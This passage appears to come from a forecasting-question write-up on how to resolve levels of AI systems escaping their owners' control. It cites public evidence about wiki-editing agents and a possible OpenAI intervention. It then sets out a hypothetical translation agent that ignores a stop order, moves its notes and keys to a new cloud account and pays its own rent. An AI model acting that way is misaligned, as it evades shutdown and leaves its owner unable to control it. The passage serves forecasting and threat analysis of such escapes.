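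The wiki agents don't reach Level 1, because posting on a site that anyone can edit is not the same as running commands on its owner's computers. For Level 2, the public evidence is suggestive but incomplete. The researchers quoted in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) thought the sudden fall in activity was "likely due to OpenAI intervention". That would put a stop attempt at around 21 or 22 June, and agents edited the wiki again on 1 and 2 July, more than seven days later. OpenAI's logs would show whether staff had intervened and whether the July edits came from the same system. Until OpenAI releases them, the resolver can't fairly rule either way. Level 3 would need a stop attempt no later than 2 June, and nothing public suggests that OpenAI made one.

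For the last case, imagine a programmer who uses a public model to set up a translation agent on one rented A100. After two months, the programmer orders the agent to stop and closes its cloud account. The agent has already opened an account with another cloud company and moved its notes and keys there. It earns $1,600 a month after expenses other than rent, and its rent is $1,460, so it can continue indefinitely if its customers stay.

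If the programmer never thinks about the agent again, nobody has a reason to investigate, because the cloud company is paid on time and the translation customers have no complaints. All three levels then resolve as not confirmed, although a system has escaped its owner's control and is supporting itself. Now suppose a customer contacts the programmer 40 days later about an invoice. The programmer has a dated record of the order to stop. The cloud company confirms that the agent's original notes are on its server and that no person has logged in, and the payment firm confirms where the money came from. Levels 2 and 3 then resolve yes, even though the evidence concerns only one machine.

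A forecaster might think there is a 30% chance that such an agent will exist during the question's two years and, if it does, a 10% chance that anyone will find and report it in time. If this were the only way to reach Level 3, the right forecast for that level would be 3%.
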